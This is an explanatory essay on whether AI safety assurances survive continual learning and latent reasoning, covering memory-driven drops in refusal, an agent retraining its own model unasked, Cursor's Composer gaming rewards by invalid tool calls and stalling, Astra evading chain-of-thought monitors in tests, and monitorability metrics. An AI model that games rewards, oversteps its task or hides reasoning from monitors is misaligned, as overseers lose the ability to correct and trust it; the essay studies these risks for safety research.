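As of late 2026, leading products routinely do the first two and seldom the third. Claude's memory of a user is a separate database that the model consults, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained early in the year. In May, Anthropic added "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, looks for patterns and reorganises its stored memories (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). The weights stay the same throughout. One reason is cost. Samuel Knoche points out in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that providers save money by running many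 users' requests through the same weights at once, which would be harder if every user had a different set.

The coding company Cursor is an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company updates its Composer model. Cursor collects billions of tokens of use, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it, all in about five hours. Each version is still fixed until the next one replaces it, so Cursor has kept the usual sequence and sped it up. But Cursor could replace the model more than 30 times during a safety evaluation that takes a week.

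In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-weight model edited some of its own weights during a conversation, without the usual training procedure, and got better at problems it had not seen. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained the model it ran on without being told to.

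### Fixed weights with a growing memory

The Oxford account sets memory aside as the easier case, because people can delete a harmful document but do not know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a fair point about repairs, but several experiments have found that a growing memory can make an agent less safe even when its weights never change and none of its memories is harmful.

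Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs and then asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of such requests before it had the strategies, but only 54.4% with them in its prompt. It carried out 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining 25%. The experiment tested one agent built on one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B.

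Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models on three sets of harmful requests, using memories that came only from harmless tasks. The share of harmful requests that the agents carried out rose in all 21 comparisons, by about 2 to 14 percentage points. Some of the smaller increases could be due to chance, but it is hard to explain increases in all 21 comparisons by chance.

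A longer prompt can also make a model behave differently, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In one test, on web-browsing tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests with no memories, 51% with them and 38% with the extra instructions. The increase therefore came mostly from the content of the memories. They were records of how to get things done, and they seem to have made the agents more willing to act when they should have refused.

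Agents can also rewrite their own instructions and tools. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gave personal assistants a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records, and let them revise their instructions, memory or tools after each task. It then searched for safety tests on later tasks that these agents would fail but identical agents, which had not been allowed to revise anything, would pass. The revised agents failed 316 of the 720 selected tests, and the unchanged agents failed none. This selection exaggerates the difference. Across all the tests tried during the search, the revised agents failed 32% of the time and the unchanged ones 24%. Those figures also come from a search for failures, so neither is an estimate of how often such agents fail in ordinary use.

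The revisions usually made sense when the agent wrote them. One agent changed a tool so that it removed private details only on request, which was convenient for the current task but unsafe for later ones. The revised agents completed more of the later tasks (47% compared with 36%), so a developer who looked only at usefulness would want to keep the revisions.

In all three experiments, the model had not changed since its safety tests. The coverage assumption still failed, because people use the whole system and the tests had covered that system only when its memory was empty.

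### How learning in the weights could change behaviour

At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that if models keep learning after deployment, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". One reason is that neural networks tend to overwrite old skills as they learn new ones, and a model's habit of refusing harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned.

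In laboratory experiments, Shao and colleagues compared open models before and after the models trained on tasks they had generated themselves. Safety scores fell in every model. After this training, one computer-use agent stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. It is still a prediction that a leading commercial model would lose its safety training through daily use. Companies can mix safety examples into each update, which these experiments did not do.

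Rewards from users can also teach a model the wrong lesson, as has already happened in a commercial product. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty for failing. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

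Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report. That holds for cheating that annoys users or changes a metric the company monitors, as when Composer's rate of edits fell. But some bad behaviour pleases users. The Oxford account describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from people who push back when it refuses. Most of them have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to give in, even to the few who do not. Nobody has reported this in a released product.

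Memory can produce a similar effect without any training. Shao and colleagues gave leading models invented records of past customer service, sales, medical and financial work, in which certain actions had earned good ratings. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated those actions even though they now harmed the customer or the company. One agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for. Because the records were invented, the result shows that models can behave this way but not how often they would in real use.

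More speculatively, an agent might revise its values by thinking about them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that agents will reflect on their goals when those goals conflict, for example when being helpful would mean being less honest. An agent might settle the conflict by adopting a simpler and broader principle, much as some people begin with ordinary moral intuitions and end up as utilitarians. The new principle could be better than the old values or much worse. Until recently such a conclusion disappeared when the session ended, but an agent with a memory can save it, and agents that share a memory, as Anthropic already allows, can pass it on. The essay presents this as a forecast, however, and gives no example of a deployed agent revising its values and saving the result.

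### Passing every test and failing after one update

Before releasing a model, a developer would like to know whether updates could damage its safety. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, ICML 2026) proves that black-box tests, which examine only a model's outputs, cannot establish this. Under mild technical conditions, for any list of forbidden answers and any update data, a model can avoid every forbidden answer now and still give one after a single training step on that data. No number of black-box tests can rule this out, even if the data is harmless and unrelated to the forbidden answers.

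Two models with the same outputs can respond differently to the same training step, because the effect of an update depends on the weights. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. With a = 1 and b = 1, it returns the input unchanged. A second model with a = 10 and b = 0.1 does the same, so no test of outputs can tell them apart. Suppose each model is then trained for one step on an example in which the input is 1 and the right answer is 2. With a step size of 0.01 and half the squared error as the loss, the first model's answer moves from 1 to about 1.02, while the second's moves from 1 to about 2.

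According to a second theorem, the number of forbidden answers a model can hide in this way may grow in proportion to its spare parameters, without limit.

Bakman and colleagues then checked whether real language models could behave like this. They deliberately produced fragile versions of two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and tested them before and after one training step on harmless data. The tests covered harmful requests, honesty on trivia questions, and facts about invented people that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The fragile Llama model gave these results:

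| Test | Before the update | After a step on general instructions | After a step on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 54.9% | 6.2% | 54.9% |
| Disclosure of private facts, from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The general instructions were 32 everyday examples that the researchers had also used to produce the model. A different set of everyday instructions had nearly the same effect. The mathematics problems had little effect, so the hidden behaviour depended on the kind of update.

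The original Llama model barely changed after any of these updates. For example, its rate of safe responses to the same harmful requests fell from 97.5% to 97.3% after the step on general instructions. Bakman and colleagues say it is an open question whether ordinary training ever produces a model as fragile as theirs. They also concede that the fragile language models, unlike the models in the proof, do not give exactly the same outputs as safe ones, so thorough enough tests might find them.

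The paper therefore gives little reason to think that today's models are about to fail in this way. It does show that passing a test does not guarantee that a model will still pass after a harmless update. The theorem does not prevent a developer from applying the update and testing the result. But a customer may download a model and train it further without testing it, or a system may learn so often that nobody tests each new state.

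### Readable memories, limits on drift and repeated tests

The simplest precaution is to keep what an agent learns in readable text. Memories in Claude Managed Agents are files, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that a log records which agent and session each one came from. Developers can restore an earlier version or delete content. The blogger HunterJay predicts in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that such memories will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. If so, companies will have less reason to let models learn by changing their weights.

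Text may not be enough for the hardest work. Byrnes doubts that language models can invent whole new fields of knowledge, but thinks that if they can, they will need to update their weights to do it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies might then keep such agents mostly for internal use and release tested snapshots of them. The fixed-weights assumption would then hold for the released snapshots but not for the agents the company's own staff used.

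Being able to read an agent's memories is also a limited safeguard. Someone could have spotted the assistant's change to its privacy tool by reading the new version. But in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, every memory was harmless by itself, so a reviewer looking for a dangerous one would have found nothing to delete. Text files are easier to copy than weights, so a bad habit can spread more easily between agents.

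The Oxford account proposes limiting how far a deployed system may drift from the state that testers evaluated, and requiring a new evaluation if it exceeds the limit. It is hard to choose what to measure. In the two-weight example, neither of the second model's weights moved by more than 0.1, yet its answer doubled. A cap on memory has a similar weakness, since the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested consulted only three memories at each step. A limit on changes in behaviour would be more useful, but someone would have to keep testing the system to enforce it.

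Cursor's practice suggests that frequent testing is feasible when all users share one model, although Jackson and colleagues describe general checks for regressions and mention no separate safety tests. Testing is much harder when each user's agent has its own memory, because a company with a million users then has a million different systems to test. A system that learns continuously might also learn from the tests themselves and get better at passing them without becoming safer. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose pausing learning during each measurement, which should prevent this.

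They would also put a system through long periods of simulated use before release, measuring its behaviour at intervals to see how it tends to change. This could find common problems, such as the decline in refusals. But two agents with almost identical histories might behave very differently, and real use might lead to a stable pattern of behaviour that never appeared in simulation. Nobody yet knows how common either problem is. One example would be enough to show that either problem exists, but uneventful simulations could not rule it out, however many were run.

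Another option is to check inside the model whether the parts responsible for refusing harmful requests are still intact. The theorem about black-box tests does not rule this out. The hope, according to the Oxford account, is that such checks could run on every batch of updates and catch damage before it affects behaviour, but researchers do not yet have tools that can follow these parts as a model learns.

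Persistent memory could also make agents safer. A developer who discovers a mistake after release could quickly make a lasting correction. An honest agent that remembers what it did last month can give a better account of it, and investigators can check its notes as another record. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for the first benefit. When they included memories of refusing harmful requests, their agents behaved more safely but also began to refuse harmless ones. The notes help investigators only if people can read them. If an agent stored its memories as raw numbers, it might even use them to reason without writing anything down.

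## Checking the assumption that a model must reason in readable text

Developers supervise AI agents partly by having a second model read the chain of thought each agent writes as it works. The second model flags anything that suggests an intention to misbehave, so that the developer can block the action or look into it. This is reassuring only if a model cannot do long and complicated reasoning without writing it down. In the two-premise form, premise 1 is that standard transformers have this limit, and the coverage assumption is that leading models will continue to be standard transformers. The researchers who made the argument stated this assumption and named the kind of design that would break it.

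### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, gave the argument its best-known form. The 41 people who signed the paper included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The most severe harms, such as sabotage that has to escape detection, probably require a lot of planning.
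2. Planning requires working memory, somewhere to keep an intermediate result until a later step uses it.
3. In a standard transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. It can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the token that the model produces, which enters the first layer on the next pass.
4. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought.
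5. Models learn from human text to use words with their usual meanings, so by default people can understand what a model writes there.

To illustrate the third step, suppose a model has 60 layers, and layer 40 computes a result while processing one token. Layers 41 to 60 can use that result for any later token, but layer 10 cannot. Each further step that builds on the result has to happen in a higher layer, and there are none after layer 60. Producing another 1,000 tokens helps only if those tokens carry the result.

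Steps 3 and 4 follow from the design of the transformer, and the theorems about chains of thought support them. The other steps depend on empirical evidence. For example, Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms probably require difficult reasoning, but they call this an open question.

They wrote that models reasoning in their internal states "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts" and would lose the safety advantage. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published an *Issue Brief* advising developers, "all else equal", to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until researchers can get similar insight by examining a model's internals.

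### Short tasks and misleading text

Even for a standard transformer, the argument applies only to tasks too long for one forward pass. An agent authorized to pay invoices can approve a bad one without an elaborate plan. Korbak and colleagues expect such cases to become more common as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work.

On short tasks, a monitor depends on the model's habit of thinking aloud. This habit has been useful because models that cheat in training have often stated their intent in their chains of thought, with phrases like "Let's hack". Unlike a limit of the architecture, though, the habit can fade as training changes. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far came from the habit and how much from such a limit.

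The text may also misreport the reasoning. The argument shows that some of the reasoning behind a hard task appears in the chain of thought, but the part a monitor needs might not. If developers reward only correct results during training, nothing keeps the model's intermediate text readable, and if they train the text itself to look acceptable, it may become a less faithful record. Korbak and colleagues therefore present monitoring as one of several layers of protection, and warn that a benign chain of thought on an easy task is not strong evidence of safety.

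Reading a model's chain of thought is still a valuable layer of oversight. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

### Designs that reason without text

In 2024, researchers at Meta introduced Coconut, a method that lets a language model reason without writing out its steps. A model normally uses its final hidden state, the numbers from its last layer, only to choose the next token. Coconut skips that choice and feeds the hidden state back in as the next input. After a fixed number of these latent steps, a marker switches the model back to ordinary text for its answer. The researchers start training with a model that reasons in words, then replace its written steps with latent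 ones, one step at a time, until no written steps are left.

This removes the bottleneck in step 3 of the argument, because the last layer's results now reach the first layer without being converted to text. They also carry much more detail than a token would. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys about 16 bits, while the hidden state of even GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, contains 768 numbers.

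A looped transformer is a less drastic change. It runs each token through the same layers several times before producing the next one. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B. It uses its 22 layers twice, so it is as deep as a 44-layer model but stores about half as many weights. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times. These models can do more computation between tokens, but their long reasoning still has to pass through text.

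### Whether researchers can read latent reasoning

Latent reasoning would matter less to safety if people could translate it back into words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tried this on Coconut and a similar design called CODI, using models built from GPT-2 Small. In one of their arithmetic problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the model must work out how long she spends on three crosswords and eight sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. They converted each latent state into the tokens it most resembled and looked for these intermediate results. This method recovered the expected solution for 71% to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly, but only 24% to 36% of those they answered wrongly.

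The first result is encouraging because it suggests that the models solved the problems the way a person would. But the method looks for a solution that the researchers already know. A safety monitor has to detect reasoning that nobody expected, and the wrong answers are the closest thing to that in this experiment.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that the models often did not need their latent steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models frequently gave the same answers when the researchers cut the latent reasoning short or removed it. So either the puzzles were too easy, or the benefit came from the way the models were trained. A model that really depended on thousands of latent steps might be much harder to read. An earlier study of a looped design provides some evidence for this, as converting internal states into words gave less meaningful results as the depth increased.

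Google DeepMind has had more success with DiffusionGemma, which drafts a passage and refines it over many rounds, carrying internal states from each round to the next. The company's researchers report that they can often work out what these states encode. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) welcomes this work but predicts that such methods will work less well as models grow and will not fully replace a readable chain of thought.

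### What leading companies are using

Google's DiffusionGemma carries unreadable states through its work, but it is not the company's main product. No leading company is known to use Coconut's method in its most capable model. The nearest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two days before its release in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique would make less of the model's thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, also called looping.

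OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026) notes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Raschka thinks Astra is probably looped, but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit his statement.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. The Frontier Model Forum's recommendation is weaker than a red line because it applies only when all else is equal, and looping makes a model cheaper to run. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

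If the report is accurate, Astra still has to write out its long reasoning. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors in tests that instructed it to try. OpenAI also says that Astra misbehaves less than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of internal coding work.

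Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the decline comes from the architecture. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes him as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain of thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear, but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. Whatever the cause, the reassurance can weaken while every leading model still reasons in text, because a model that does more reasoning in each pass needs to write less.

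Some of the loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to keep their reasoning informative made them easier to monitor, including models that had already become harder to monitor. It is not yet clear whether the gains survive further training.

### Opaque serial depth

The argument depends on how much a model can do between readable steps, so it would help to measure that. Engineers disagree about what counts as a layer, which makes counting layers an unreliable measure. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead uses circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory.

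A circuit breaks a computation into simple operations, called gates, that each take one or two numbers. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Operations that can happen at the same time don't add to each other's depth, so adding eight numbers has a depth of 3, because the circuit adds four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a small network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies and applies its fixed rule, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four products in two rounds and applies its rule, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds in the same way, for a depth of 3, so the network's total depth is 9.

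The depth of a neural network is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a table of every possible input and its answer would count. A model's opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between consecutive readable points, such as written tokens.

Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, but any circuit that works gives an upper limit. That is the useful direction for a reassurance, since a low limit guarantees that the model cannot do longer reasoning out of sight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these limits by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, each at its maximum text length:

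| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

Most of the steps in these figures are additions inside large multiplications, so the figures don't count thoughts and are informative mainly when compared with one another. Text length hardly affects them. Doubling it adds 8 to the depth of the smallest model, or less than 0.2%.

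Other designs behave very differently as they do more work. Leaving out factors that grow only logarithmically, the depth increases as follows:

| Design | What the depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | The number of layers |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | The number of layers plus the number of tokens |
| Latent chain of thought, as in Coconut | The number of layers times the number of latent steps |
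| Lasting memory stored as raw numbers | The number of times the model uses the memory, with no fixed limit |

### NLS depth

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left that to whoever does the calculation. They suggested either testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, or considering what training had shaped the text to do. Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, turned the second suggestion into a fixed standard and called the resulting measure natural-language-rooted node-separated depth, or NLS depth.

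Under their standard, a model's output counts as a readable point if it meets three conditions. Pretraining must have taught the model to produce material there that people understand, such as prose, code or images. The developer must not have added new kinds of output, apart from a few markers with fixed meanings. The developer also must not have changed the model so that it treats the output as some other kind of data. Coconut's hidden states fail because they are not tokens.

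All of this can be determined from the architecture, the training plan and how the developer intends to run the model. A company could therefore calculate the NLS depth of a proposed model before training it, while the design is still easy to change. Tests of monitorability need a trained model, and their results depend on which tasks the testers choose and how hard they test the model.

However, NLS depth does not reflect what ordinary training does to the text. If reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's NLS depth would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues designed it this way because nobody can predict before training how readable the text will be.

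Their worked example is Gemma3-1B, which has 26 layers. In 22 of them a token can draw on a window of 512 tokens, and in the other four on the full 32,768. Each of the 22 has a depth of at most 73. The other four have a depth of 79, because adding 32,768 terms in pairs takes 15 rounds, compared with nine for 512. Choosing the output token adds 32:

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

This is less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model. The main reason is that Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so several operations can count as one. The two papers' figures are therefore not directly comparable.

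No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and depth is growing slowly. It has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses for each token. Under standard scaling rules, that number grows as the square root of training compute, so depth grows as the eighth root. If compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 22%, each year and double every three or four years.

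Latent reasoning would break this trend at once. If Gemma3-1B fed its hidden state back as Coconut does, and did so 1,000 times, its depth would be nearly two million, more than 100 times that of the deepest open model. Even nine passes in a row would give this very small model a depth of more than 17,000. Looping adds less depth. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models. That would be several years of ordinary growth in one release, but far less than the increase from a switch to latent reasoning.

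### Whether companies should publish the number

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models, including prototypes that only staff use, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside evaluators would verify the figures without having to see the designs. They could interview employees and give them a confidential way to report a false figure. Companies would also publish their policy on architectures that allow more latent reasoning, and let outside experts review and repeat their tests of monitorability.

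Besides garbled text, the number would miss better training that lets a model do more in one pass without adding a layer. It is also a poor guide to groups of agents that exchange internal states instead of messages, which could hide a great deal of joint work while adding little depth. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total amount of computation that happens without passing through text, which would reveal such a group.

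A high NLS depth can also be a false alarm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth because each of its 61 layers runs a small balancing calculation twice, with a depth of about 100 each time. Each calculation uses only 16 numbers as input and no learned weights, so it cannot be doing hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition and think a company could explain such a case without revealing much.

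Companies have commercial reasons to refuse. Redwood Research concedes that its proposal would mean sharing some intellectual property. Competitors could infer from a sudden rise in depth that a new design works and is worth copying, and many safety researchers also want to prevent such copying. Prototypes are the most sensitive. A company that reports a rise also invites the kind of criticism that OpenAI received over Astra, while a rival that says nothing avoids it. These are reasons for a rule that applies to every leading company, since a voluntary one would penalise those who comply.

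The objection about secrecy is weaker for the depth figure alone. Pachocki published one himself to calm the reaction to Astra, and outsiders still cannot tell whether the model is looped. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that he had also co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report on monitorability. But his figure is hard to use, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, so outsiders don't know what depth the factor of two multiplies, and because the comparison skips the models in between. Redwood Research proposes that companies state depth as a multiple of an open model's, with both calculated by the same published method. The shared method matters because the choice of method alone changed the figure for Gemma 3 1B by a factor of 2.3, more than the difference Pachocki described.

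The proposal seems worth adopting mainly to detect a change to latent reasoning, which would increase the reported depth by far too much for the choice of method to hide. It would reveal much less about a gradual decline in monitorability. OpenAI tested the finished Astra model and published the result, which is how outsiders know it is harder to monitor. They could not have learned this from a depth report showing a twofold or threefold increase.

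## Estimating the risk that remains if the assumption fails

Relying on an assumption that will probably hold can still leave a serious risk. For example, leading models may well keep reasoning in readable text for years, but researchers have already built models that do not. A developer who relies on such an assumption needs to estimate how likely it is to fail and how much harm would follow if it did.

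### When the argument may be unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to combine these estimates. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(A) · P(X | A) + P(¬A) · P(X | ¬A)

Here P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X | ¬A) is its probability if the argument is unsound. A safety report gives only P(X | A), because no argument can fully account for its own errors. Even concluding that the catastrophe is impossible only sets P(X | A) to zero and doesn't change the rest of the formula.

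Suppose a company puts the risk of a disaster from its agents at 0.1%, on the assumption that a monitor can read their reasoning. Suppose also that this assumption has a 20% chance of failing, and that the risk would then be 10%. With these made-up numbers, the total is

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0208

or about 2.1%, some twenty times the company's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which the assumption fails. A perfect monitor, which would cut the 0.1% to zero, would lower the total only to 2.0%, while halving the chance of failure would lower it to 1.1%.

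For a reassurance in the two-premise form, P(A) is the chance that both premises are true. When a proof makes premise 1 nearly certain, as it did for perceptrons, P(¬A) is almost entirely the chance that the coverage assumption fails. P(X | ¬A) is usually harder to estimate. A sensible starting point is the probability a well-informed person would have given if nobody had made the argument.

Extra uncertainty can be as likely to lower an estimate as to raise it when the stated risk is 50%, but almost any correction to a risk of one in a billion will be upwards. Ord and colleagues take a report with that figure and suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and one in 1,000 that the catastrophe happens if the argument is flawed. This gives a total risk of just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's estimate. They apply the same doubt to their own paper.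 Even a reader who is 90% sure that their method is wrong, and that the report's figure should stand, ends up at about one in ten million.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a new thermonuclear bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons. The bomb produced 15. Its fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

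Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that 40% of the lithium in the fuel was the isotope lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would not react, according to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data. But the fast neutrons from fusion can also split lithium-7, which produces more tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions.

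The designers' mistake was to assume that lithium-6 was the only lithium that mattered, and better measurements of it would not have revealed the error. Other accounts give the prediction as 5 to 6 or 4 to 8 megatons, but even 8 megatons is only about half the actual yield. These ranges were too low because a range calculated from a model covers only the uncertainty that the model includes.

Ord and colleagues call this a failure of the model. They distinguish it from errors of calculation, such as the confusion between imperial and metric units that led NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, and from gaps in the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin, for example, estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay helps to keep it warm. Checking the arithmetic can find errors of calculation, but not an omitted reaction or an undiscovered source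 of heat.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists faced a similar problem when critics asked whether the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a microscopic black hole that would consume the Earth. Stephen Hawking had predicted that black holes give off radiation and shrink, so a tiny one should vanish almost at once. CERN's 2003 safety report relied on this prediction, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute. But no experiment had detected the radiation, and by 2008 the physicist William Unruh had begun to question the prediction.

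CERN's next safety report put more weight on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that strike the Earth. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² of them had hit the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. That is equivalent to running the LHC's whole planned programme about 100,000 times, and the Earth has survived. The argument does not depend on a theory of what the collisions produce, so it covers many other feared products as well as black holes.

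The cosmic-ray argument assumes that cosmic-ray collisions and collider collisions are alike in every way that matters, but what they produce can differ in speed. Anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while something made by two beams meeting head-on could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answer that an electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth even if it started fast. A neutral one would stop inside a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser, and those stars have survived too. The paper also argues that a black hole that could not evaporate would probably be unable to lose its charge either, because both processes depend on similar principles.

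Ord and colleagues approve of layers like these, in which each argument covers part of the gap left by the one before. If three arguments each had a 1% chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, all three would fail together one time in a million, which is a great improvement on any one of them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the CERN report, spoke in a talk of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Layering does not justify that figure, because nobody can be that sure that an argument contains no mistake.

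An earlier cosmic-ray argument for the safety of an American collider at Brookhaven did contain a flaw. Nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw did not mean that the collider was dangerous.

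If nobody can estimate P(X | ¬A), assessors can still work out how low it would have to be for the total risk to be acceptable. Ord and colleagues supposed that people would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, out of a world population of 6.5 billion. If the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the probability of a disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. In the monitor example, a company that would accept a total risk of 0.5% has to show that, if the monitor can no longer read the agents' reasoning, the risk is below 2.1%.

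Reassurances about AI cannot draw on a natural record like the one cosmic rays provide for the safety of particle colliders, because superhuman machines do not occur in nature. Developers can still use several layers of protection, provided the layers do not all depend on the same assumption. If an agent's reasoning became unreadable, restricting its access to money and passwords would still help, but adding a second monitor that reads the same reasoning would not.

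### How likely a change of design is

The main doubt about a collider was whether physicists understood it. With AI, developers might also switch to a different design, and past design changes give some idea of how soon. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander used those changes to answer people who say that AGI is too far away to worry about because it needs a new paradigm.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, his post on the subject, applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted longer will probably go on lasting longer. His figures fit a simple version of it. If the present paradigm has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

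T / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so the chance that it lasts another three years is 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance that something replaces it in that time. For deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance of replacement reaches 25% after about five years. A need for a new paradigm is therefore a poor reason to assume that AGI is decades away.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows how such a rule can arise. Suppose a paradigm faces the same risk k of replacement every year, but nobody knows k, and at first every value up to some high maximum seems equally likely. Each year without a replacement makes the high values less plausible, and after T years the value k has a weight of e^(−kT). If the risk is k, the chance of lasting t more years is e^(−kt). The weighted average of these chances is very close to T / (T + t). The estimate changes only because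 observers learn more about k, so the paradigm does not have to become harder to replace as it ages.

The answer depends heavily on when the clock starts. Alexander lists several landmarks on the way to current models, and the rule gives a different result for each:

| Clock starts with | Age in 2026 | Chance of replacement within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 5% |
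| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 16% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 25% |
| RLHF and chatbots (2022) | 4 years | 43% |
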